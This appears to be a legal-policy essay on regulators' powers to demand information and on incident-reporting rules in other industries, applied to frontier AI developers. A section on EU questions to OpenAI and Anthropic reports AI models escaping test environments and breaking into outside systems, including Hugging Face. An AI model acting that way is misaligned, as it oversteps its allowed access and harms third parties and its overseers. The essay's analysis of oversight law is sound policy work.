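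Companies fought this kind of order hardest in the 1970s. A conglomerate that made soup, tyres and electric motors usually published only one combined profit figure, so outsiders couldn't tell which of its markets were unusually profitable. The FTC wanted figures for each line of business. According to *Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (1975), a decision of the federal trial court in Manhattan, the agency's reasons included planning its antitrust work better and helping investors find promising industries. Neither reason depended on any one company's figures being important.

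In August 1975 the FTC ordered 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their results for 1974. A second survey, on corporate patterns, covered such things as the value of shipments and significant acquisitions. Hundreds of companies resisted in several federal courts. The US Chamber of Commerce was a party by the time of *In re FTC Corporate Patterns Report Litigation* (1977), in the federal trial court in Washington. The companies objected to the whole exercise rather than to a few questions, partly because they would have to divide shared costs between product lines in ways their own accounts did not.

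The trial court ordered the companies to file, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978). The D.C. Circuit explained that the FTC planned to add the figures together within each market category to identify where in the economy profits were high or low. As in the data-centre survey, gaps would have made the totals unreliable, and the most profitable company in a category might well have decided that its own figures didn't matter.

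A lawful form can still be a poor use of time. In 1979 the GAO, which audits for Congress, approved the FTC's Line of Business form for the fourth time, but told the FTC to start assessing the programme's benefits against its costs. The FTC collected data for only four years, 1974 to 1977. David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer used the figures in a 1987 book showing that many businesses became less profitable after a conglomerate bought them. The finding was valuable but came a decade too late for anyone who had hoped to stop those mergers. An AI regulator that collects answers mainly to find patterns could face the same delay.

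### Who checks the questions?

The GAO was reviewing the Line of Business form because Congress wanted someone outside an agency to check its paperwork. In the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, Congress gave that job to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's staff. A federal agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must publish them for comment and get OMB's approval. OMB considers whether the agency needs the information and whether it has "practical utility", which broadly means that the agency can process and use it in time.

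The Paperwork Reduction Act's requirement of "practical utility" is the closest thing in this area of law to a materiality threshold. If an agency has only two analysts and neither plans to read the answers to a question, OMB can make the agency remove it. But OMB reviews the form before anyone answers it, and once it has approved a question, a company can't omit its answer because it considers the number unimportant. If the agency skips the approval process, the act protects companies from any penalty for not answering.

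The act has gaps that matter for frontier AI. It doesn't bind the states, so California and New York can write their forms without OMB's approval. It also exempts investigations of particular companies. An agency that questions nine companies or fewer may not need approval either, which is why the FTC often keeps its special-report orders to nine recipients. Its 2024 and 2025 orders to AI companies went to five and seven recipients. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers worth questioning. OMB's regulations presume that a form sent to most of an industry reaches at least ten recipients, but an agency could try to show that the industry has fewer than ten companies.

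Courts also limit how quickly a regulator can punish a refusal. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could face arrest, six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this down because the owner had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. It didn't object to hotels having to keep the registers. Under an AI law, an inspector who demanded a developer's test logs on the spot and fined it the same day for refusing would face the same objection. A written questionnaire with a deadline, and a hearing before any penalty, would probably be acceptable. The ruling did not cover emergencies, and a model running out of control on someone's network might count as one.

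### Secrets handed to the government

The main precedent on trade secrets that companies give to the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to register its pesticides before it could sell them, so it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on their safety. The EPA could then use the research when considering competitors' applications, and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes one.

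Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. If the EPA broke that guarantee, the company might be entitled to compensation. From late 1978, the law set out in advance how the EPA might use and disclose companies' data. The Court reasoned that a company submitting data on those terms, in exchange for permission to sell its product, had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. Where Monsanto might have a claim, it could seek compensation but could not stop the programme.

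A regulator that promises confidentiality will probably get better answers, but it gives companies grounds to sue if it later publishes them. A legislature could avoid that claim by announcing from the start that it will publish everything, but companies might then disclose very little.

California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, but that claim has so far done no better than its free-speech claim. Its best precedent may be *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each cigarette brand for possible publication. But California's summaries reveal much less than a recipe. To win, xAI would probably have to identify a specific secret fact that the summary must include.

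### Lies, blanks and confessions

Materiality still matters when a company gives a false answer. The main federal law on false statements makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to the government about something material. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court treated a false statement as material if it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision, or could influence it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that it did. The law also covers a scheme to hide a material fact that a person has a duty to disclose, and a compulsory question can create that duty.

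The rule on answering and the rule on lying can thus have different materiality limits. If a developer tells a federal agency that 42 people work on testing when it knows the number is 40, it has broken a complete-answer rule, but a jury might well find the lie too trivial to be a crime. A conviction is far more likely if the true number is four. Congress can leave the materiality limit out of a law against lying, as it did in the bank-loan law considered in *US v Wells*, and the census fine for wilfully false answers doesn't mention materiality either.

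A company can't refuse to answer on the ground that the truth would incriminate it. The US Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination belongs to people and not to corporations. An engineer who disabled a safety check could therefore decline to answer personally, but the company would still have to answer. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), it must appoint someone who can do so without personal risk, using whatever information the company has. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) added that an employee who keeps company records must hand them over even if doing so would incriminate him, although prosecutors can't use the fact that he handed them over as evidence against him personally.

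EU law gives companies a little more protection. Under the EU's main competition regulation, which Wahl (2015) quotes in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, companies "cannot be forced to admit that they have committed an infringement" but must answer factual questions, even if the facts help to prove one. The Commission could therefore make a developer state when it assessed a model's cyber risks, but it probably couldn't make the developer answer "Did you fail to assess them adequately?" American speech law makes a similar distinction between facts and opinions, though for a different reason.

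### Necessary for what?

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine can reach the act's usual ceiling of 3% of turnover, compared with 1% for such answers in competition cases.

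Neither article has an exception for immaterial gaps. A provider that left question 31 blank because it thought the answer was trivial would have given incomplete information. But the Commission must consider how serious a breach is when setting a fine, so a trivial gap should lead to a small fine or none.

No court has yet interpreted Article 91. Its wording closely follows that of the Commission's existing powers in competition investigations, so the cases on those powers are the best guide. In March 2011 the Commission was investigating a suspected cement cartel and sent HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire with eleven sets of questions. The Commission asked for details of a considerable number of transactions in twelve countries over ten years. The company had twelve weeks to answer the first ten sets and two weeks to answer the last, which concerned meetings and other contacts. The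 company asked for another 18 weeks, and the Commission refused.

In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's demand for information. The Commission had explained its purpose in a few lines about import restrictions, market sharing, price coordination and other related practices in the markets for cement and related products. The Court could not tell from this which products or suspicions the Commission had in mind. A judge who doesn't know the purpose of a demand can't decide whether an answer is necessary for that purpose.

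The ruling was fairly narrow. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) points out that the Court did not directly criticise the burden of the questionnaire. The same 94-page questionnaire might have survived if the Commission had given better reasons for it. The judgment also came almost five years after the questions, when the Commission had already dropped the cartel investigation for lack of conclusive evidence.

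How good the reasons have to be depends partly on how far the investigation has got, according to Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*. In the cement case the Commission had begun inspecting companies more than two years earlier, so it could reasonably have been more specific. Advocate General Wahl, who advised the Court in this group of cases, suggested that precise questions can make up for vague reasons because they show what the regulator is looking for. But the cement questions were so numerous and varied that he found it very hard to see what connected many of them.

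If the Commission sent AI developers a general questionnaire with forty questions about staffing, energy, testing and customers, and said only that it was checking compliance with the AI Act, a developer could cite *HeidelbergCement* to argue that the request was not adequately explained. A request with five questions about one incident would need much less explanation.

### Almost a million documents

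Meta's dispute with the Commission tested how much a regulator can demand once it has given proper reasons. The Commission suspected Meta of abusing a dominant position through its use of data and its Marketplace service. In March 2019 it asked for internal documents by category, and Meta sent only a handful. In November it switched to search terms and required Meta to hand over every document a search found. The first request of this kind covered the files of 58 people. After months of negotiation, the Commission cut the number of people to three in May 2020, as Alessi (2026) recounts in *T-451/20*, a set of slides on the case.

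Meta sued, arguing that the searches would still find a great many irrelevant and private documents. Some search terms were common phrases, such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and Meta risked a daily fine of €8 million if it did not comply, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request to hand over* (2023). Meta handed over almost a million documents during the case. The Commission later agreed to a separate procedure, called a virtual data room, for documents that were unrelated to Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data.

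The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed Meta's challenge in May 2023. It required only that the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it decide whether Meta had broken the law. The Commission did not have to justify each search term separately. The judges were willing to consider whether particular terms were too vague, but only those Meta had specifically challenged.

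Meta appealed, and one of its objections seems quite strong. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) records its complaint that the General Court had considered "an overall assessment" of necessity inappropriate. A regulator could ask a thousand questions, each with some connection to its investigation, and still ask for far more than it needs. If judges look at the questions only one at a time, nobody considers the total. PYMNTS reported that the Commission's lawyer responded at the hearing that officials had kept closely to limits Meta itself had proposed, and that the list of terms was much shorter than Meta claimed.

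On 26 February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to reject the appeal. *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), a press release from the Court, reports his view that quantity alone can't determine whether a request is necessary and proportionate, and that a request can be lawful even if it brings in many irrelevant documents. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who then began their deliberations.

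On 3 June 2026 the General Court went further, upholding the Commission's requests to the French media companies Vivendi and Lagardère in its investigation into whether Vivendi took control of Lagardère too early. Mondaq's *Procedural Themes In EU Merger Enforcement* reports that the request to Vivendi named fifteen people, some of them journalists, and used about a hundred search terms. It covered messages on their private phones if they had used those phones for work even once. The judges accepted that this could seriously intrude on private life, but found the time limits, named individuals and special safeguards sufficient. According to Mondaq's *Vivendi/Lagardère*, when one message matched a search term, Vivendi had to produce the whole conversation from the period covered, because officials needed the context.

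These cases are about documents that already exist. A questionnaire can be harder to answer, since a company may have to count or calculate something it has never needed to know. That was part of X's complaint in Britain, where Meta, TikTok and X challenged demands for detailed data made by Ofcom, the online safety regulator. London's High Court ruled against them on 30 October 2026, according to The News International's *Meta, TikTok and X lose legal fight over UK online safety rules*. Sada El-Balad's *ضربة قانونية لـ ميتا وتيك توك وإكس* reported that the judges were not convinced the burden was excessive, partly because the companies had not raised it with Ofcom when they received the demands. Morton Salt had similarly failed to raise the burden with its regulator first.

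To count near misses, an AI developer might need someone to read thousands of test logs. These rulings suggest that a court would expect the developer to tell the regulator how long that would take, with evidence, before asking a judge for relief.

### Europe's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first prominent test of these powers in AI concerns break-ins by AI models in summer 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's Claude models had also got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of the independent scientific experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia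 indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that, on the experts' advice, the office questioned both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

Each company received two requests, and the Commission had the replies by 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments afterwards. These questions are mostly factual and have a fairly obvious common purpose, so they look much safer than the cement questionnaire. They also cover information that a materiality rule could exclude. A developer might reasonably consider a brief intrusion with no damage minor, but it can't leave that intrusion out when asked for the total number of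 incidents.

The Commission's planned formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said staff were assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. Anthropic thought it was running a simulation. On this reading, the exclusion still covers a model that escapes by accident during testing.

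The Commission has several possible answers. One official told reporters that the Commission would not enforce the rules during the test phase, but that the act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes some sense, since the victims did not agree to take part in research. But it means a developer learns whether the act covered a test only after the test has gone wrong. Article 55 provides a firmer argument, because it requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. And if a model was already on sale when the test took place, the exclusion would be hard to use, because it covers only the period before release.

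The dispute over the exemption doesn't necessarily excuse a company from answering, because the Commission can't tell whether a model was still in testing without asking when the company released it and where it was running. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943). It enforced a subpoena against a company that denied the law covered the factories concerned, because the agency was entitled to investigate coverage first. EU judges might be more cautious, since information about a plainly exempt test would not be necessary to assess compliance.

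### One question under three tests

Under *Morton Salt*, an agency with authority over AI safety testing could almost certainly require a developer to say how many people checked the network settings before each of its cybersecurity tests last year. The question is specific, and it concerns the sort of mistake that connected Claude to the internet. The agency would not have to explain what it planned to do with the number.

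In the EU, the outcome would depend on the purpose the Commission had given for its request. The answer would probably be necessary if the Commission was investigating whether the developer took adequate precautions against models escaping from tests, but it would not be necessary if the Commission was investigating how the developer respects copyright. If the Commission had given only a vague purpose, a court might annul the request without deciding whether the number was useful.

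Under a materiality limit, the developer would have to judge whether its own answer mattered. It could leave out that two people checked the settings every time, since that would probably not affect any decision. If nobody checked them, the regulator would certainly want to know. The developer with the most embarrassing answer would therefore have the clearest duty to give it, but also the strongest reason to decide that it was immaterial. The regulator would also lose the comparison between companies. It might not realise that nobody checking was unusual unless it heard from the four developers at which two people did.

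The case for a materiality limit would be stronger if the developer had run 6,000 tests. An engineer might need five minutes per test to find out who checked it, or 500 hours in total. Under a materiality limit, the developer could report only the tests where the settings were wrong, perhaps three. If requests only had to be relevant and necessary, the regulator could still ask about all 6,000, and the developer would have to persuade it to accept a sample.

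## How do other industries decide what must be reported?

Under a materiality threshold, a developer that found three badly configured tests among 6,000 would have to decide for itself whether to report them. Companies in older industries often have more guidance. The operator of a nuclear plant checks an event against a list. A bank counts the customers affected and the hours lost. A public company still has to judge what a reasonable shareholder would consider important, but its lawyers can draw on fifty years of court decisions.

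### Cyberattacks on public companies

US public companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a rule that began to apply in December 2023. The SEC's guide to the rule repeats the test from *TSC*, so a company must judge each incident as an investor would. The filings are public and are meant to help people make investment and voting decisions.

A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. If it finds an intruder on Monday 2 March 2026 and decides on Friday 13 March that the intrusion is material, it must file by Thursday 19 March. If it takes another month to decide, the deadline moves back by a month. The main safeguard is an instruction to decide "without unreasonable delay". The Attorney General can postpone a filing, by up to 120 days in extraordinary national-security cases.

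In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), writing as director of the SEC's corporation finance division, told companies to weigh harm to their reputation and customer relationships, and the chance of lawsuits or regulatory action, as well as financial losses. Some incidents are so serious that a company must file before it knows their impact, and amend the filing later. Gerding also encouraged companies to report incidents they consider immaterial, or have not yet judged, under a different heading, so that investors don't confuse them with material ones.

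Materiality also limits what the filing must contain. The SEC's proposed rule listed specific facts to report, including when the company discovered the incident and whether anyone had stolen or altered data. The final rule replaced this list with the "material aspects" of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the company, according to a comparison by the law firm Debevoise (2023). A company must therefore judge materiality when deciding both whether to file and what to include.

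In April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind or significantly narrow Item 1.05, freewritings.law (2026) reports. SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). Item 1.05 already has a materiality trigger, so that goal doesn't settle what should happen to it.

### Data breaches and bank failures in Europe

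The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes reporting the default. Under Article 33, an organisation that suffers a personal-data breach must tell its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences, and what the organisation is doing about them. The organisation can send this information in stages.

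Article 33 also requires the organisation to keep a record of every breach, including the ones it doesn't report, so that the authority can check its decisions. A company that called every breach low-risk would therefore leave evidence of its bad judgement. SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to keep a record of the incidents they decide not to report.

The EU may soon reverse the assumption in Article 33. A European Commission proposal would require organisations to report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk", within 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025). The Council, which represents the member states, kept that higher threshold in the position it agreed in October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy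 concerns*), so the current rule still applies.

The proposal raises the level of risk that triggers a report, and it also changes the default when the level is unknown. Suppose a clinic emails a list of appointments to the wrong supplier and can't tell whether anyone there opened it. Today the clinic should probably report, because it can't say that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal it probably wouldn't have to, because it can't say that a high risk is likely. AI developers often can't tell how risky an incident is either, so the default could matter as much to them as the higher threshold.

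For banks, insurers and other financial firms, the EU has replaced much of the judgement with arithmetic. The rules under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) set what they call "materiality thresholds", but most of these are numbers. An IT incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss or meets at least two of a set of criteria, which include:

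- more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients, are affected
- the incident lasts over 24 hours, or a service supporting a critical function is down for over two hours
- the effects reach at least two EU countries
- the costs and losses exceed €100,000

If a bank's payment system fails for two and a half hours and 12% of the clients who use it can't pay their bills, the bank meets two criteria, length of outage and share of clients affected, and must report. If the outage lasts an hour and fifty minutes, the bank meets only the second and may not have to report. Some other criteria, such as damage to reputation, require more judgment.

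If small incidents with the same apparent root cause happen at least twice in six months, a firm also has to consider them together, and they can count as one major incident. This rule covers some patterns that a case-by-case test would miss, but only within a single firm.

The deadlines also limit delay. A firm has to send an initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the incident becomes major only later, the firm has four hours from then. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month after that. All three reports use a standard template and go to the firm's financial supervisor, whose main concern is whether the financial system will keep working.

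### Faulty devices and unexpected reactions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. They usually have 30 days from becoming aware of the event, but only five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

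The malfunction trigger covers near misses and relies on the manufacturer's judgement. The manufacturer has to judge what the fault could do to a patient, not whether the FDA would find the report important, so an engineer and a doctor can discuss the question without knowing anything about the FDA's plans. The manufacturer must also keep records of how it decided whether each event was reportable, much as the GDPR requires a log of breaches.

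The standard form covers the patient, the device, the event and what the manufacturer found when it investigated. Under FDA rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. An AI law could include the same protection.

For drug trials, the company or institution running the trial (the sponsor) must report any "serious and unexpected suspected adverse reaction". Each word excludes something:

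- *Serious* covers outcomes such as death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability.
- *Unexpected* means that the trial's reference document on the drug does not list the reaction, or does not list it at the severity that occurred.
- *Suspected* means that there is some evidence that the drug caused it.

The sponsor has 15 days from deciding that the case qualifies, but if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, it has only seven days from receiving the information, so a slow decision doesn't postpone the deadline. The sponsor must send the report to the FDA and to all the doctors running the trial, and must discuss in it any similar reactions it reported earlier. These rules are meant to protect the people still taking the drug.

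A reaction counts as serious if either the sponsor or the doctor treating the participant thinks it is. The doctor must immediately tell the sponsor about almost every serious event, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause. The sponsor then selects what to send to the government.

### Aircraft accidents and near misses

US aviation has separate systems for accidents and for most near misses. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent body that investigates accidents, when anyone is killed or seriously injured or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. It must also immediately notify the NTSB of listed incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control malfunction, even if everybody lands safely. The operator must send a written report on the NTSB's form within ten days of an accident, but for a listed incident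 it must do so only if the NTSB requests it.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report anything else they consider unsafe to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before publishing anything, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they were officially found to have broken a rule in the previous five years.

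Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and found few that tried both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. This separation is deliberate, because people tend to keep quiet if their report could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim counted at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA alone, for groups ranging from dispatchers to flight attendants.

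### A list for reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the most detailed list of events. An operator must report a declared emergency within one hour. It has four hours to report events such as starting a shutdown that its licence requires, and eight hours for others, such as sending a contaminated worker to an outside hospital. The four-hour list also includes a planned press release about public health and safety, presumably so that the NRC learns about the event before the press does.

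For many of these events the operator must also file a written report within 60 days. The report consists of a standard form and a narrative, and must cover the cause, the failed equipment, the possible safety consequences, the corrective action and any similar events at the plant. The early call helps the NRC respond to an emergency, and the later report helps it and other operators learn from the event.

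Some of the deadlines in these long-standing rules may change, because a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within eighteen months.

### Crashes involving automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no general law on reporting crashes by self-driving cars. In 2021 it used its investigative powers to issue a Standing General Order to named manufacturers and operators. The order works like a permanent information request, and NHTSA uses the answers mainly to look for safety defects.

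A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that controls both steering and speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It must report these crashes even if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The company doesn't have to admit that its software was at fault. It fills in a fixed form on the vehicle, the road, the weather, the injuries and the moments before the crash, and can answer "unknown" in many fields.

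NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. The amendment also set a $1,000 minimum for property damage in minor crashes involving automated driving systems, which companies report monthly. It stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only reportable result was a towed vehicle. NHTSA raised the threshold by changing the numbers and outcomes that trigger a report, but still did not let companies decide whether a crash was important.

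### The unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but nobody has to report anything under it yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still going on in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

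The proposed CIRCIA rules would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that they would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes the main kinds of substantial incident: a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety, a significant disruption of operations, and a significant compromise through a third party. Nearly all of these categories depend on an adjective such as "substantial", "serious" or "significant".

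Much of the delay is over details like those AI legislators are now discussing. Companies complained about scope, cost and overlap with other federal rules, and asked for clearer definitions. Meanwhile, CISA published a longer version of its voluntary form in November 2026. The form uses a standard vocabulary for attack techniques so analysts can connect incidents that the companies involved see as unrelated.

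### The rules side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Who judges | Contents | Deadline | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public-company cyber incidents (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Material incident | Company, as a reasonable investor would | Material aspects and impact, in its own words | 4 business days from materiality decision | SEC and the public | Inform investors |
| EU personal-data breaches (GDPR, Article 33) | Any breach unless risk to people is unlikely | Organisation responsible for the data | Nature, rough numbers, consequences, remedies | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority | Protect the people in the data |
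| EU financial IT incidents (DORA) | Critical service affected, plus an intrusion or two other criteria | Firm, using mostly numerical criteria | Standard template in three stages | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; later reports follow | Financial supervisor | Keep financial services running |
| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | Manufacturer; hospitals for deaths and injuries | Standard form on patient, device and event | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Find dangerous devices |
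| US drug trials | Serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | Sponsor, with doctors also judging seriousness | Case details and analysis of similar cases | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | FDA and trial doctors | Protect participants |
| US aircraft accidents | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or listed incident | Operator | Standard form, for incidents only on request | Immediate notice; form within 10 days of an accident | NTSB | Find causes |
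| US aviation safety concerns (voluntary) | Anything the reporter thinks unsafe | Individual reporter | Short form and narrative | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | NASA | Learn from mistakes |
| US nuclear plants | Listed event | Operator | Telephone notice, then form with cause and corrective action | 1, 4 or 8 hours; written report within 60 days | NRC | Respond to emergencies and learn |
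| US automated vehicles (Standing General Order) | Crash with listed outcome and system on in the last 30 seconds | Company | Fixed crash form | 5 days; monthly for minor crashes | NHTSA | Find safety defects |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | Company | Standard form | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Detect attacks and warn others |

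Only the investor disclosure rules require a company to judge whether its information would matter to investors. The aviation, nuclear and vehicle rules mostly list the events or outcomes that must be reported. A control-room operator with four hours to report can check a list much faster than a committee can agree on what is important. A list also gives the company at fault less room to excuse itself from reporting.

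Investor rules also use lists, however. Most of Form 8-K is a list of events, such as a change of auditor, that companies must report without judging whether they are material. The SEC needed a materiality test for cyberattacks because companies suffer them constantly and most do no lasting damage. The choice between a list and a materiality test seems to depend at least as much on how frequent and varied the events are as on who reads the reports.

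Safety lists also contain words that need judgement. An NRC operator has to report a plant condition that "significantly degrades plant safety", and the device rule depends on what is "likely". Safety rules and materiality tests usually differ in what people have to judge. Most safety rules make them assess the physical harm a machine caused or nearly caused, while materiality also makes them assess whether the information would matter to somebody else's decision. DORA is harder to place because it starts from the principle that only material incidents should count, but defines most of what is material in advance.

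Once an event must be reported, nearly all these regimes require a standard form or a fixed list of contents. Item 1.05 is the clearest exception, since the SEC dropped its proposed list. The NTSB's treatment of incidents is a partial exception, because a telephone call may be enough. Under the other regimes, companies can't omit a required item because they think it unimportant, but they don't always have to have all the information at once. The GDPR, DORA and the NRC all allow a short early notice and require a fuller account later. California's AI law makes the fuller account optional.

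### A fault that almost kills someone

Suppose the software controlling a machine freezes for eight seconds and then restarts. Nobody is hurt, but somebody could easily have died. Whether a regulator hears about it depends mostly on what kind of machine it is.

If a hospital pump keeps pushing a powerful drug into a patient until a nurse pulls out the line, the manufacturer must report the malfunction to the FDA even if the patient is unharmed, because a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure somebody. But the manufacturer can report only what it learns about. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer may never hear about it if the nurse simply fetches another pump. If the drug is part of a trial, the trial rule doesn't require a report either, because the patient had no reaction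 to the drug.

If the software that runs an airliner's flight controls fails, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately, even if the pilots recover. Flight-control failure is on the list of events that require immediate notice. The pilots can also report the event to NASA, including any mistakes they made.

If a freeze at a nuclear plant could have prevented a safety system from doing its job, the operator must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours and submit a written report within 60 days. The operator generally doesn't have to report a failed part under this requirement if a second, independent part of the same system was working and could have done the job.

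If a car's driving software freezes and the car misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres, the company has nothing to report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, because there was no crash. If the same freeze made the car scrape a parked van and do $1,500 of damage, the company would have to include the crash in a monthly report. The company would separately have to tell NHTSA if it concluded that the software had a safety defect, but the near miss alone wouldn't trigger that duty.

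An American company would almost certainly not have to report a program that freezes on its own under the SEC's cyber rule or CIRCIA, because both concern unauthorised events. DORA applies only to financial firms. The GDPR could apply in an unusual case, such as if the fault had swapped two patients' allergy records. A European hospital might then have to report a personal-data breach because the patients were at risk.

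SB 53 treats near misses most like the car regime does, except for its deception trigger. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act includes a near-miss item, which makes it closer to the device rule.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A frontier AI regulator would receive reports from very few companies. CISA would receive about 316,000 unnecessary reports a year if each organisation under CIRCIA sent one. An AI regulator would receive about 5,500 a year even if 15 developers, the most that Commerce expected its compute rule to cover, each sent one every day. Over-reporting is therefore a smaller concern for AI, but it remains a concern because a developer that runs ten million agent sessions a day, and finds something odd in one of every 100,000, would have 100 events a day to consider.

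The small number of developers also weakens the usual protections for those who report. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous by deleting a name and a flight number because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. If an AI regulator published an anonymous account of a new model's strange behaviour, it could have come from perhaps five companies, and people in the industry could often guess which one.

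Other industries have also had time to agree on what counts as bad. Countries rate nuclear events on an international scale from 0 to 7, and doctors running cancer trials grade side effects from 1 to 5. In AI, Wei and Heim found no consensus even on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that two public databases of AI incidents use conflicting definitions of harm, so researchers can't easily compare them. A legislature can invent thresholds like DORA's 10% of clients, but that one relies on something banks already know how to count, and no similar unit exists for a model's lies.

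Much of what worries AI regulators also happens where outsiders can't see it. Other people are usually present when a driverless car crashes on a public road or a pump fails in a hospital, but a developer may be the only witness to a near miss in its laboratory. Nuclear plants and drug trials are closer comparisons because important events there also happen behind closed doors, but their reporting rules don't rely only on the company's account. The NRC has long stationed its own inspectors at the plants, and the doctors in a trial often work for a hospital rather than for the drug company.

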